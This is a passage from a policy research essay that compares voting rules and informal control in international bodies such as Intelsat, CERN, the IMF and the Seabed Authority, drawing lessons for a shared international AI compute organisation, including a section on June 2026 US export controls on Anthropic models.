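The negotiations began in February 1969, when Intelsat had 69 members, and took 27 months. Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation for most of that time, recalled in COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985) that the other members wanted a truly international organisation because the existing one was "very much a creature of the United States". The American opening position, set out in a restricted briefing paper, *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, was to keep COMSAT as manager, at least for the time being, and give the assembly of all members a minor role.

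France was among the hardest to satisfy. The breakthrough came in 1970, when Japan and Australia proposed a package of compromises. Washburn thought COMSAT gave way because its managers saw that a growing organisation would have to change. He had negotiated the deal himself, so he may have made COMSAT sound more willing than it was.

The permanent treaty, INTELSAT (1971), set votes on the Board of Governors by each member's use of the satellites and capped any governor at 40% of the total. The board divided any surplus equally among the other governors, which proportionally helped the smallest most. If the United States accounted for 52% of use on a board of 21, the surplus of 12 points would give each of the other 20 governors 0.6 points. A governor with 1.5% would rise to 2.1%, and one with 10% to 10.6%.

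The cap alone would have left the American veto intact, because substantive decisions needed two thirds of the votes and the other governors would have had only 60%. The negotiators therefore let a decision pass either with the support of at least four governors holding two thirds of the votes or with the support of all but three governors, however few votes they held. If the board had 21 governors, 18 of them could overrule the United States and two allies.

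| | 1964 agreement | 1971 treaty |
|---|---|---|
| American share of the votes | 61%, with a floor of 50.6% | Share of use, up to 40% |
| Could the United States pass ordinary decisions alone? | Yes | No |
| Extra votes it needed for important decisions | 12.5%, or 8.5% for some after 60 days | 26.7% if it held 40%, from at least three other governors |
| Partners it needed to block an important decision | None | Three governors |

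The treaty also closed less obvious gaps. If the board had always needed two thirds of the votes to be present, the United States, with 40%, could have prevented a meeting by staying away. So the treaty also let the board meet when all but three governors attended. Each governor had one vote on procedural questions, and the governors could overrule a chairman who wrongly labelled a question as procedural or substantive. An assembly of governments sat above the board and met every two years, with one vote for each state.

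Replacing COMSAT as manager took longer than changing the votes. COMSAT kept a contract to run the system for six years after the treaty took effect in February 1973. For the first few years, Intelsat's secretary general could observe COMSAT's major contract negotiations but not take part in them. A director general, whom the board appointed and the assembly confirmed, was to take office by the end of 1976 and take over the remaining management by early 1979. Even then, the treaty required him to contract out technical work as far as practicable, which gave COMSAT a chance to keep some of it.

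### Did American control decline?

American voting power in Intelsat fell. Congress's audit office, GAO, put the share held by COMSAT, the American member, at 19% in 1996, and *Communication Breakdown?* (Katkin, 2005) puts it at about 22% in 1999. This was still the largest share, but it was far below the cap on one member's votes and too small to block a two-thirds vote. Most of the decline happened because votes were tied to use. As other countries built ground stations and sent more traffic, their shares rose automatically, without a new negotiation.

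The United States could still act outside Intelsat, which mattered more as private satellites became practical. During the treaty negotiations, the Americans wanted a single global system, while the Europeans wanted the right to build regional ones. Under the compromise, a member planning a separate international system had to consult Intelsat, whose assembly would say whether the plan would cause "significant economic harm". COMSAT History Project records that the negotiators debated penalties for ignoring the assembly and decided against them.

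The United States then used the freedom the Europeans had sought. In November 1984 President Reagan declared that separate international satellite systems were in the national interest. Two months later every Intelsat member except the United States supported a resolution urging members not to create such systems between the United States and Europe. American regulators authorised one anyway, and the company PanAmSat launched its first satellite in 1988. By 1999 about 73 commercial satellites served the United States, and Intelsat owned only 13 of them, according to Katkin.

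In 2000 the US Congress passed a law requiring Intelsat to become a private company. A Senate committee had argued that no competitor in a mature market should have the advantages of an intergovernmental organisation, such as immunity from lawsuits. Many developing countries feared for their connections, particularly those with no other international carrier. Private investors bought the satellites in 2005 for $5 billion, and the new company was subject to American law. A small treaty organisation remained to protect service to poor countries, but it owned no satellites.

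Intelsat's managers had themselves come to favour privatisation, because they had to consult more than 140 members while competing with faster private firms. Fibre-optic cables had also taken much of the telephone traffic, so it would be too simple to call the privatisation an American takeover. But Intelsat could not protect its position in the American market from Congress, even though the United States had only about a fifth of the votes.

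It is harder to establish whether the cap made other states more willing to join. Sixty-nine states belonged to Intelsat before the cap existed, which suggests that they cared more about satellite service than about how votes were distributed. The promised renegotiation may have reassured them then. The committee also took most of its early decisions unanimously, so few members were outvoted.

The United States had reasons to compromise that might be weaker in AI. It wanted a diplomatic success, and it needed foreign governments to permit ground stations and reserve radio frequencies. Its share of use was also likely to fall as the network spread, so a 40% cap would not reduce its votes much for long. In AI the American share has been rising, and if that continued, a cap would take away more votes each year.

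### CERN and the separation of money from votes

At the physics laboratory CERN, a member's voting power does not depend on how much it pays. Members contribute according to their net national income, and the founding convention caps each state's required share at 25% of the total. Germany, the largest contributor, pays about a fifth, so the cap does not currently affect it. Each of the 25 member states has one vote in the CERN Council, which takes many decisions by simple majority and some important ones by a two-thirds majority.

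The ceiling on contributions limits what a rich member can lose if the others outvote it, and it keeps the laboratory from depending too heavily on one member's money. A wealthy state may accept one vote in 25 more easily if it knows the most it could have to pay. Capping contributions to a shared compute body could therefore make a cap on votes easier to accept, although the body would have to raise the rest of the money elsewhere.

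Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, suggests a similar separation for AI, so that developing countries would have a voice however little they paid. Curl would base payments on the benefit each member receives, for example by counting its researchers, and would cap each payment. Counting researchers would considerably change what members pay at CERN, where Italians make up 16.1% of the personnel and Germans 9.3%, though Germany has the larger economy.

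In 2011, during its debt crisis, Greece had to choose between paying its CERN fees and funding its own research institutes. CERN temporarily suspended the fees and let Greece stay, as Curl recounts. An organisation that got most of its income from one state could also have done this for Greece, but it could not have coped if that state had stopped paying.

Equal votes at CERN have not removed the influence of money. CERN hopes to build a larger particle collider for roughly 15 billion Swiss francs. In 2024 a German official said Germany could not afford to pay more for it. The other members could outvote Germany on many questions but would find it very hard to build the collider without its support.

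CERN is also an easier case than AI. No member provides a third of the money, let alone 72%, and the United States takes part in experiments without being a member. The convention excludes military work and requires CERN to publish its results, so a member that loses a vote still gets those results. A compute body that gave its members access to a secret and valuable model would not have this advantage.

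### The price of equal shares

The founders of the New Development Bank agreed to subscribe equal capital and hold equal votes. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa signed its treaty in 2014, and each subscribed $10 billion. Each subscription consisted of $2 billion in cash and a promise to pay the other $8 billion if the bank needed it to meet its debts. Each founder received 20% of the votes, although China's economy was more than twenty times the size of South Africa's.

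No founder can block a decision alone. The most important decisions need two thirds of the votes and the approval of four of the five founders, so any two founders can block them. A later member can hold at most 7% of the votes, and the founders together must keep at least 55%. Several states have joined on these terms, including Bangladesh, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, and each founder now has slightly less than 20% of the votes.

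The New Development Bank's founders held equal shares, which limited its capital to what the poorest of them could match. If China had wanted to contribute $30 billion, South Africa would have had to contribute the same amount. China did subscribe almost that much to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where votes largely follow capital. That bank began with $100 billion in capital, twice what the New Development Bank's founders subscribed, but China holds a veto there.

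The two banks differ in other ways. The AIIB had 57 founding members, many of them rich, which would have made it larger under almost any rule. It also has the highest credit rating, one step above S&P's rating of the New Development Bank, and this difference reflects the strength of the members as well as the amount of capital. Still, the comparison gives a rough idea of how much capital a bank may give up by limiting one member's votes, since China put about three times as much into the bank where it could have more votes.

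This drawback would be larger for AI. If eight states agreed to supply equal amounts of compute, and the smallest could supply only 3% of their combined total, the shared body would have 24% of that total. A leading power that owned 72% would keep 69% for itself and could easily outdo the body it had joined. Founders could avoid this by keeping votes equal and letting contributions differ, as CERN does, but China's choice suggests why a leading power might then give less.

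### Europe's shared supercomputers

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, is the closest existing organisation to a shared compute body. The European Union founded it in 2018 to buy supercomputers jointly with participating states, now more than thirty. The Union holds 50% of the votes on its governing board, and the states share the other 50%. When the board cannot reach consensus on its main decisions, it needs 75% of all votes, and the total includes the votes of absent members.

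The European Commission casts the Union's half of the votes, so it has a veto, but it needs half of the states' votes to pass anything. When the board votes on buying a machine, each state's share of the states' half depends on its contribution. No state can hold more than a fraction of that half, so no state, including Germany, can dominate the board.

The Commission is an unusual leading power because its partners partly control it. Most participating states belong to the EU, help set its budget and can amend EuroHPC's regulation through the Council of the European Union, so they can discipline the Commission outside the governing board. States in a global AI body would have no such control over the United States or China, so they could not assume that a 50% share would be as harmless.

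EuroHPC mostly avoids voting on how to divide computing time. The Union receives a share of each machine's time that matches its share of the costs, up to half for the most powerful machines. The country or group of countries that hosts the machine controls the rest. For example, EuroHPC allocates half the time on LUMI, in the Finnish town of Kajaani, and Finland and its partner countries divide the other half according to what each paid.

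Researchers apply for the Union's half through open calls, and experts judge the scientific quality of their proposals. A small state cannot be certain its researchers will win computing time, but it does not have to bargain for it each year. This is probably the most useful part of the EuroHPC model for a shared compute body. If the founding treaty fixes each member's time, a leading power cannot threaten to withhold it to win concessions on something else, at least while the machine is running and the host state cooperates.

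AI has changed what EuroHPC buys and whom it serves. Its original rules favoured publicly funded research and limited paid commercial use. In 2024 the EU amended them to create "AI factories", which combine supercomputers suited to AI with technical help, especially for start-ups and small companies. By October 2025 EuroHPC had chosen 19 AI factories. A small country might now worry less about getting enough computing time for its physicists than about the host's companies getting the best access.

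A further amendment in January 2026 extended EuroHPC's work to "AI gigafactories", much larger data centres that public and private partners will build. Private investors are expected to provide most of the capital. If computing time is still divided according to contributions, public bodies will control less than half of it. Control would then depend less on the governing board's votes and more on the contracts with the private owners.

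### When exporters and importers must agree

Chamber voting suits commodity trade because producers want high prices and buyers want low ones. The newest example is UNCTAD's *International Cocoa Agreement, 2026* (2026), which governments adopted in Geneva in February 2026 to replace a 2010 agreement.

Exporters as a group hold 1,000 votes, and so do importers. Every exporter gets five votes, and the agreement distributes the rest by export volume. Importers' votes depend on their imports, with a minimum of five each. The council looks for consensus first. If that fails, a proposal needs two thirds of the votes cast in each group.

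No single country may hold more than 400 votes. Côte d'Ivoire, by far the largest exporter, has exactly 400. Based on the agreement's export figures, it would have had about 420 without the cap, so it loses little. It also keeps its veto, because a proposal needs two thirds of the exporters' 1,000 votes, or 667, and the other exporters have only 600 between them. A cap of 333 would have removed the veto. However, Côte d'Ivoire cannot pass a proposal alone. Even with Ghana and Ecuador, the next two largest exporters, it would have 664 votes, three fewer than it needs.

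The European Union is exempt from the cap and has 947 of the importers' 1,000 votes. Russia has 34 and Switzerland has 19. Applying the cap would have moved 547 of the EU's votes to those two countries, which buy far less cocoa. A cap on voting weight works badly when too few other members can receive the surplus. Voting within the importers' group gives Russia and Switzerland almost no protection against the EU, but the EU still cannot pass anything over the exporters' opposition.

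The agreement has a mild safeguard against isolated objectors. If three or fewer members on one side prevent a two-thirds majority, the council votes again within 48 hours. If the second vote also fails, the proposal is rejected. The delay gives the objectors time to reconsider, or to come under pressure, but they can still block the proposal.

The organisation has little power over the cocoa trade, which may explain why its members tolerate such unequal votes. It publishes statistics and supports research, but it cannot borrow money. When Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana wanted more money for their farmers in 2019, they announced a premium of $400 a tonne themselves.

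### A double majority of states and donors

The Global Environment Facility pays for environmental projects in developing countries. It began in 1991 as a pilot at the World Bank, where the donors had most of the votes. Developing countries wanted a system closer to the UN's equal votes. In 1994 the two sides agreed on a double majority. If the Facility's council cannot reach consensus, a proposal needs support from 60% of all member countries and from donors that have provided 60% of the contributions.

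Any 75 of the 186 members can block a proposal in the count of members, so developing countries can do so without any donor's help. Donors that together gave more than 40% of the contributions can block it in the count of contributions. No single donor, including the United States, has given nearly that much, so none has a veto. The rule also prevents the donors from outvoting everyone else, which they could do if contributions alone decided.

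The council normally decides by consensus, and both sides have stayed. But donors set their contributions every four years in negotiations separate from the council's votes, and they can attach conditions. In the early 2000s the United States pressed for a formula that would favour countries with better policies and institutions. The council adopted one in 2005, although many developing countries disliked it. The double majority gave them the right to refuse, but they could not make the donors keep paying if they did.

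A compute body could use the same structure by counting both states and chips. But the United States, with 72% of the chips, could decide the chip count alone. The requirement that 60% of states approve would then be the only real protection for everyone else. The Facility's rule works more evenly because its donors are of comparable size.

### The Seabed Authority's chambers

The International Seabed Authority shows that founders may concede a lot to powerful states and still fail to attract them. The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which created the Authority, and most other industrial states did not ratify it. They objected to limits on production, a duty to share mining technology, and the prospect that developing countries would outvote them.

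Negotiators revised the mining rules in 1994, before the convention took effect. The Authority's Council has 36 members. Consumers, investors and exporters each have a chamber of four, and developing countries elected under the remaining categories form another. A substantive decision needs two thirds of the Council and fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it, so three states in a chamber of four can block a decision that the other 33 members support.

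The negotiators made approval the default for mining applications. When the Authority's technical commission recommends a plan, the Council must approve it unless two thirds of the members, including a majority in every chamber, vote against it. Investors can therefore use their chamber to protect an application as well as to block new rules. Decisions with financial consequences depend on a finance committee on which the five largest contributors have seats. Forethought notes that sharing out the proceeds of mining requires consensus.

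Most industrial states accepted the revision, and Germany, Japan, France and Britain all joined within a few years. But the negotiators had also dropped the production limits and the compulsory sharing of technology, so the chambers were only part of the reason these states joined.

The United States signed the revised agreement in 1994, but the Senate has never approved it. The voting rule does not fully explain why the United States has not joined, because the Clinton administration was prepared to accept the chambers. Opponents in the Senate objected more broadly to giving an international body authority over American companies and a share of their revenue, and no voting rule could have won over senators who did not want the body to exist.

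American absence has become more damaging to the Authority. The many possible vetoes made it harder for members to agree on rules for commercial mining, and they missed a July 2023 deadline for doing so. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law, without the Authority's approval. A chamber system can protect each group from the others but cannot restrain a power that stays outside, and slow decisions give that power another reason to go ahead alone.

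The table shows which leading powers could veto important decisions.

| Body and rule | Leading power's share | Veto? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964: the largest member's votes plus 12.5 points | United States, 61% | Yes | The network grew quickly, and the other members pressed for new terms |
| Intelsat, 1971: 40% cap, with two ways to pass a decision | United States, at most 40% and about 22% by 1999 | No | American votes declined, but the United States authorised rivals and Congress mandated privatisation |
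| CERN: payments by income, one vote per state | Germany, about 20% of the money and one vote in 25 | No | Stable, though large projects still need the main contributors |
| New Development Bank: equal capital and votes for the founders | China, just under 20% | No | No founder dominates, but capital is limited |
| EuroHPC: half the votes for the EU, half for states, 75% to pass | European Union, 50% | Yes | Joint purchases work, and computing time largely follows contributions |
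| Cocoa agreement: two thirds of exporters' and of importers' votes | EU, 94.7% of importers' votes; Côte d'Ivoire, 40% of exporters' | Yes, both | Neither side can impose decisions on the other, in a body with few powers |
| Global Environment Facility: 60% of members and of contributions | No donor near 40% of contributions | No | Donors and recipients have stayed, but donors control new money |
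| Seabed Authority: two thirds of the Council, and no chamber opposed | United States, no vote because it has not joined | No | Most industrial states joined, but the United States did not |

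## How can a power control a body without winning votes?

The United States held only about a fifth of the votes in Intelsat when Congress made the organisation privatise. A power index would not have measured this pressure, because it did not pass through the board. Strong members also get their way inside organisations without voting, through practices the organisations' treaties do not mention. Political scientists call this informal governance.

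### Why weaker members put up with exceptions

The main theory comes from Randall Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011), which draws on the IMF's archives and interviews with its staff and directors. Stone begins by arguing that a state that could manage well on its own (one with a good "outside option") cannot convincingly promise to obey a rule that would hurt it badly in a crisis, because everyone knows it could leave. Weaker states can make that promise because they have no better alternative.

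*Informal governance in international organizations* (Stone, 2013) summarizes the resulting exchange, which is unwritten. In ordinary times, the weaker members have more formal control than their strength would justify. In return, they let the leading power take over policy temporarily when its interests are strongly affected.

A leading power and a weaker member might both accept a body whose rules the leading power can override in a crisis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one year in five brings a crisis, and that the leading power gains 5 from the body in each ordinary year but would lose 40 in a crisis year if it followed the rules. Over five years it would gain 20 and lose 40, so it would leave. If it can override the rules in the crisis year and loses only 5 from bad publicity, it comes out 15 ahead and stays. A weaker member that gains 10 in each ordinary year and loses 15 when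 overridden comes out 25 ahead over the same period. It would do better outside the body only if overrides came in more than two years out of five.

If meddling is too easy, the leading power will do it all the time and the other states will leave, but if it is too hard, the leading power will leave. Stone thinks the difficulty depends mainly on who makes the decisions. Judges are hard to influence because they have to give legal reasons. An executive with wide discretion is much easier to influence, because a telephone call isn't recorded in the minutes.

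In early 1995, Mexico was close to default, and the US Congress would not approve the Clinton administration's plan to help. At Washington's urging, the IMF's management offered $17.8 billion, almost seven times Mexico's quota and the largest loan the Fund had ever made. Several European governments complained that they had little time to consider it and abstained, but the loan went ahead.

Stone also tested the theory on the IMF's records of which loan conditions borrowers met and which ones the Fund waived. If the theory is right, the IMF makes exceptions when the United States pushes for them, and only for countries that matter to the United States and urgently need money. He found that American interests affected the size of loans, their terms and how strictly the IMF enforced those terms.

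Other researchers think the formal rules explain more of American influence in the IMF than Stone allows. Stone's theory also fits the European Union less well. Mareike Kleine, whose work Stone discusses, finds that EU governments depart from the voting rules to help governments in trouble at home, whether or not they are powerful.

Stone expects more informality where power is more unequal and where the leading power's interests change quickly. Both conditions hold in AI, so the members of an AI body should expect many exceptions, whatever voting rules the treaty sets.

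### Loans to members of the Security Council

Favouritism is hard to prove, because a country that gets a generous loan may need one. Economists get around this problem by studying the UN Security Council's ten elected seats. Their holders serve for two years and cannot stand again immediately, and in some regions countries more or less take turns. When a country's turn comes, its vote becomes valuable to the great powers, but its economy does not usually change.

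*Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2008) applied this design to data on 197 countries from 1951 to 2004. Countries were more likely to be in an IMF programme while they sat on the Council, even after allowing for their economic and political circumstances. The paper also found evidence that their programmes had fewer conditions. In a later study of up to 314 IMF loans to 101 countries between 1992 and 2008, the same team found that Council members received about 30% fewer conditions.

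The pattern is similar at the World Bank. *Development aid and international politics* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009) found that Council members received more World Bank projects, though not larger loans, in data on 157 countries from 1970 to 2004. In 2006, Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found that American aid to a country rose by 59% when it joined the Council, and aid from UN agencies rose by 8%.

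None of this shows that members voted as the United States wished. Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2018) therefore collected voting records from 1960 to 2015 for *Buying Votes and International Organizations*. American allies that voted with the United States received more aid directly from Washington. Less friendly states that did so received IMF loans instead, and those that voted against it received neither reward. This is the "dirty work" hypothesis of the paper's subtitle. A government may not want to be seen paying a regime it dislikes, and it can use an international organisation to hide its role.

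Japan and the United States hold equal shares in the Asian Development Bank and about 13% of the votes each, so any difference in their influence must come from something other than votes. Every president of the bank has been Japanese. Christopher Kilby (2006) compared lending to the bank's developing members with their needs and with the interests of the two donors, and found that Japan had systematic influence over where the money went. Daniel Lim and James Vreeland (2013) applied the Security Council test to 24 borrowers from 1968 to 2009 and found that Council members got more from the bank, particularly after 1985, when Japan began to assert itself there.

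A compute body that awarded chip-hours to applicants would be open to the same kind of favouritism. No single award would look suspicious, and researchers could detect the pattern in the lending bodies only because they had decades of published loan records.

### Staff, senior posts and the agenda

A leading power may get what it wants from a body without asking for it. *Pleasing the Principal*, by Richard Clark and Lindsay Dolan (2021), found that the World Bank required fewer policy reforms, and on less sensitive subjects, from borrowers that voted with the United States at the UN. Clark and Dolan found no sign that these borrowers were trading votes for American intervention. They suggest instead that the bank's staff, perhaps without realising it, design programmes that the US government will like. This is harder to prevent than open pressure because there is no instruction to forbid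 or expose.

A power can also gain influence over a body by choosing who runs it. The World Bank's president is by custom an American and the IMF's managing director a European, although neither body's treaty requires it. A powerful member can also force out an official it dislikes. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, headed the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants. In 2002 the United States, which paid 22% of the budget, accused him of mismanagement and demanded his removal. Bustani said the real reason was his attempt to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have complicated the case for war. The members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. A tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he had already been replaced.

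Governments can also use the inspectors they lend to an international body for their own purposes. The UN commission that searched Iraq for weapons in the 1990s depended on experts and equipment from member states, and in 1999 American officials admitted that the United States had used the commission's inspections to gather intelligence. The commission's successor hired inspectors as UN employees and paid them out of Iraqi oil revenue. An AI inspectorate would also have reason to borrow staff, because few people can evaluate an advanced model and most of them work for American or Chinese organisations.

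A power that controls a body's staff often controls its agenda too. IMF staff negotiate a programme with the borrower and bring the finished version to the executive board, which has hardly ever rejected one. Stone describes this combination of a weak board and strong management as a back channel for American control.

A smaller group may settle a proposal before it reaches an organisation. For about three decades, the G7 governments gave the IMF guidance and set the limits of trade negotiations. The United States largely controlled the G7's agenda, and the other members tended to defer to its proposals. If the other members resisted, it could threaten to move the discussion to another group, such as the G10 or the G20.

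### Money

United Nations members have a legal duty to pay their assessed dues. The United States is assessed 22% of the regular budget and China 20%. The United States paid nothing in 2025, while demanding reforms in exchange for its support. It paid $160 million in February 2026, after the secretary-general warned of "imminent financial collapse", and in August it told Congress that it planned to pay another $850 million, according to Business Standard's *US plans to pay $850 million of $5 billion it owes*. Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026) reports that the United States still owed $4.26 billion at the end of September.

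The UN cut its 2026 budget by 15% and its staff by 19%. The General Assembly approved the cuts, but under financial pressure that one member had done most to create. China had also paid late, though by September it had settled its regular dues for the year.

The penalty for not paying is weak. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member loses its vote in the General Assembly once it owes as much as its dues for the previous two years. A UN spokesman reminded Washington of this in January (CGTN, 2026). But the United States would lose only one of the Assembly's 193 votes and would keep its veto in the Security Council. Domestic law can also hold a member's payments below its assessment. Congress has capped American payments for peacekeeping at 25% of the budget since 1994. The UN now assesses the American share at 26.15%, and the unpaid difference has been building up.

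Voluntary money gives donors more direct control, because they can earmark it for projects they choose. Curl notes that voluntary contributions make up more than three quarters of the WHO's budget and 95% of the International Organization for Migration's. Some observers thought the WHO was slow to declare the coronavirus an emergency because it feared losing Chinese money. The evidence for that motive is thin, but an AI body would often be tempted to hold back for the same reason, since a finding that one country's models are dangerous helps that country's rivals.

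A power can also put pressure on inspectorates through their funding. The United States has reportedly limited funding to two WMD verification agencies that the State Department itself had described as serving American security (Stricker, 2026, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*).

### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two AI models. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to selected partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered the company to bar every foreign national from both models, whether inside or outside the United States. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no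 reliable way to check users' nationality at such short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, but the company trained a new filter to block the technique. On 26 June the Commerce Department let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

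The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day, 19 days after the order. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick wrote in his letter that the department could require a new licence if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, as techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports.

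The legal basis was new. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, finds no precedent for a licence requirement that covers every foreigner. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the order took effect at once, and the department lifted it before a court could settle the question. The department did not consult other agencies first, and an official told Congress in July that it did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

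A shared body that ran its models in American data centres could face an order like this one. Most of its users, and many of its staff, would be foreign nationals. Members might hold 60% of the votes and own 60% of the chips but still be unable to log in, because the technicians and companies running the data centres would have to obey American law. China could do the same to a body on its territory, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization, which has its seat in Shanghai.

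Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, thinks Europeans overreacted. He argues that the US government was responding to an alleged security flaw with the only tool it had, and that it would be unlikely to coerce its allies by ordering its most profitable companies to stop selling to them. That is a reasonable view of what happened in June, but it is less reassuring for a shared body. Anthropic lost American customers and revenue while the models were off, which gave Washington a reason to settle quickly. If Washington cut foreign members off from a shared data centre, those members would suffer most of the harm.

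A state can also control a body by supplying its chips. A data centre in Switzerland would be outside American territory, but it would probably use American-designed chips, and since 2022 the United States has claimed authority over many advanced chips made abroad with American technology. If it refused to license new ones, the centre could keep running but would fall a little further behind each year.

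The European Union tried to protect itself against this risk in June by joining Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. Reiners reports that the EU's negotiator mainly asked for guaranteed access to American chips and models, and did not get it. The EU did get an informal assurance that it would not have to copy American export controls, for example on the chip-making machines of the Dutch company ASML. Those machines give Europe its strongest leverage, since the leading chip factories cannot do without them.

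### Leaving, or threatening to

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the government to withdraw from 66 organisations. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists 31 UN bodies and 35 others. They include the UN's climate convention and climate panel, the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise and the International Cotton Advisory Committee. A UN member cannot formally resign from a UN department, so for UN bodies the order defined withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law allows. In late October the United States was still leaving more than 30 of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026).

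The United States left the climate panel even though the panel approves its key documents by consensus, which let the United States block any sentence it disliked. The list of bodies it left does not include the IMF and the World Bank, where it has vetoes, or ICAO and the International Telecommunication Union, where it has no special voting rights but needs the services. This suggests that voting power alone does not explain why it stays. Many of the bodies it left work on climate, development or human rights, and the administration objected to their purpose. A leading power probably stays where it needs something that it cannot easily get elsewhere.

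Stone argues that an outside option is most useful when a state does not have to exercise it. A state can extract concessions by threatening to leave, but once it has left, it no longer takes part in decisions. In the UN, American absence gives more room for influence to China, which pays nearly as much. An AI body would have no such replacement. If a member with 72% of the compute left, the body's rules would cover at most the remaining 28%.

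### When small states sell their votes

If every state has an equal vote, a rich state could try to buy the support of small ones. The 97 least populous members of the UN are a majority of its 193 states but have less than 5% of the world's people. Their support would be easiest to buy on subjects that matter little to them.

The International Whaling Commission is the best-known example of states recruiting new members to change the outcome of votes. Each member has one vote, and binding changes to the whaling rules need three quarters of the votes cast. Opponents of whaling encouraged sympathetic countries to join, and in 1982 they won a ban on commercial whaling by 25 votes to 7. Japan later recruited members of its own. Both sides now include landlocked countries, such as Mongolia, which has usually supported whaling, and Austria, which opposes it.

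In 2001 a senior Japanese fisheries official told Australian television that Japan used aid and diplomacy to win support. His government denied buying votes. Andrew Miller and Nives Dolšak (2007) and Jonathan Strand and John Tuman (2012) have since found statistical links between Japanese aid and support for Japan's position in the International Whaling Commission. These links do not prove that Japan bought votes, because it may have given aid to countries that already agreed with it. But several recipients had no whaling industry and no obvious reason to care about whaling.

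The voting threshold determined what these votes could achieve. In 2006 Japan's side passed a declaration against the ban by 33 votes to 32, but it had no legal effect, because lifting the ban required a three-quarters majority. When 64 members vote, only 17 are needed to block a proposal. In 2018 a proposed whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic failed despite winning 39 votes to 25. A high threshold therefore makes it much more expensive to buy enough votes to pass a rule than to block one.

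Vote buying is a problem for a double majority of states and compute, because only the count of states would restrain the United States. The votes in that count are the cheapest to buy, and the United States could offer computing time for them, which costs it little and which poor countries badly need.

### Remedies and their weaknesses

Founders can do something about each of these channels, though no remedy is complete.

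| Channel | Remedy | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld dues | Assessed contributions, a cap on any member's share and a reserve paid in advance | A large member may still refuse, and a cap makes the others pay more |
| Earmarked gifts | Several donors for each project, with a limit on each donor's share | Donors may give less |
| Senior posts and staff | Posts that rotate, staff hired directly and dismissal only for stated causes | Short terms leave more power with permanent staff, who may still try to please the leading power |
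| Agenda | A right for any small group of members to force a vote | Members can settle the matter elsewhere beforehand |
| Host state's law | A treaty that exempts the body from export controls and protects its premises | Nobody can make the host obey it |
| Equipment in one country | Data centres in several countries | Higher costs, slower training and often the same chip supplier |
| Control of a model | Access only with several states' approval | The approving states can block each other |
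| Chip supply | Long-term licences and a stock of spare chips | Chips age quickly, and an exporter can revoke a licence |
| Exit | A notice period and a deposit that leavers forfeit | The leaver may not pay, and a large deposit may keep it from joining |
| Bought votes | Published aid and voting records, or secret ballots | Records rarely prove a deal, and secret ballots hide votes from citizens too |

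Host-state treaties have a mixed record. The United States agreed in 1947 not to obstruct people travelling to the UN's headquarters in New York. But in 1988 it refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, and the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him. In 2025 it refused one to President Mahmoud Abbas, who spoke by video. The UN could work around both refusals because it needed only another room or a video link, but an AI body could not relocate a data centre so easily.

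Spreading the equipment works better against this danger, because no single host can then switch off everything. With four equal sites in four countries, losing one leaves 75% of the capacity. But large models train faster when the chips are close together, so spreading them out would slow training. The sites would also have to be of similar size. If one country held 72% of the chips, losing its site would leave only 28% of the capacity.

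Requiring several states to approve access is technically feasible. The body could encrypt a model and divide the key into five parts, so that any three states could unlock the model together but two could learn nothing about it. ICANN, the organisation that manages the internet's address system, protects its master key in a similar way. It uses two secure sites, and at least three of seven volunteers from different countries must take part at a site before anyone can use the key there. Both sites, however, are in the United States. Shared keys stop the host country from using the system alone, but not from seizing the building or turning off the power. An AI model is more exposed than a key, because it has to be unlocked whenever it runs, and whoever controls the machine might copy it then.

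Curl recommends that an AI body be able to do its core work even if all voluntary funding stopped. The body could earn some of its income by charging for audits. If about 45 AI companies each paid $200,000 for a yearly audit, an inspectorate would raise about $9 million. That would make it less dependent on governments, but much of its money would come from the companies it was supposed to check.

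An international body can enforce its exit rules only to the extent that it has leverage over the departing member. When the United States joined the WHO in 1948, it agreed to give a year's notice and settle its debts before leaving. It gave notice in January 2025 and left a year later without paying its dues for 2024 and 2025. The notice period gave the WHO a year to cut its budget, but the WHO could not enforce the debt clause because it held nothing that belonged to the United States. A compute body could gain leverage by requiring the leading power to place some of its chips in other members' countries, under an agreement that the chips stay there if that power leaves.

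## What do statistical studies and survey experiments show about voting rules?

A single case such as Intelsat cannot show what a voting rule usually does. States founded more than 300 international organisations between 1944 and 2005, so researchers can count which rules the founders chose. It is harder to measure whether a rule makes other states more willing to trust, join or pay for a body. Most evidence on this comes from surveys of ordinary citizens.

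### Which rules founders choose

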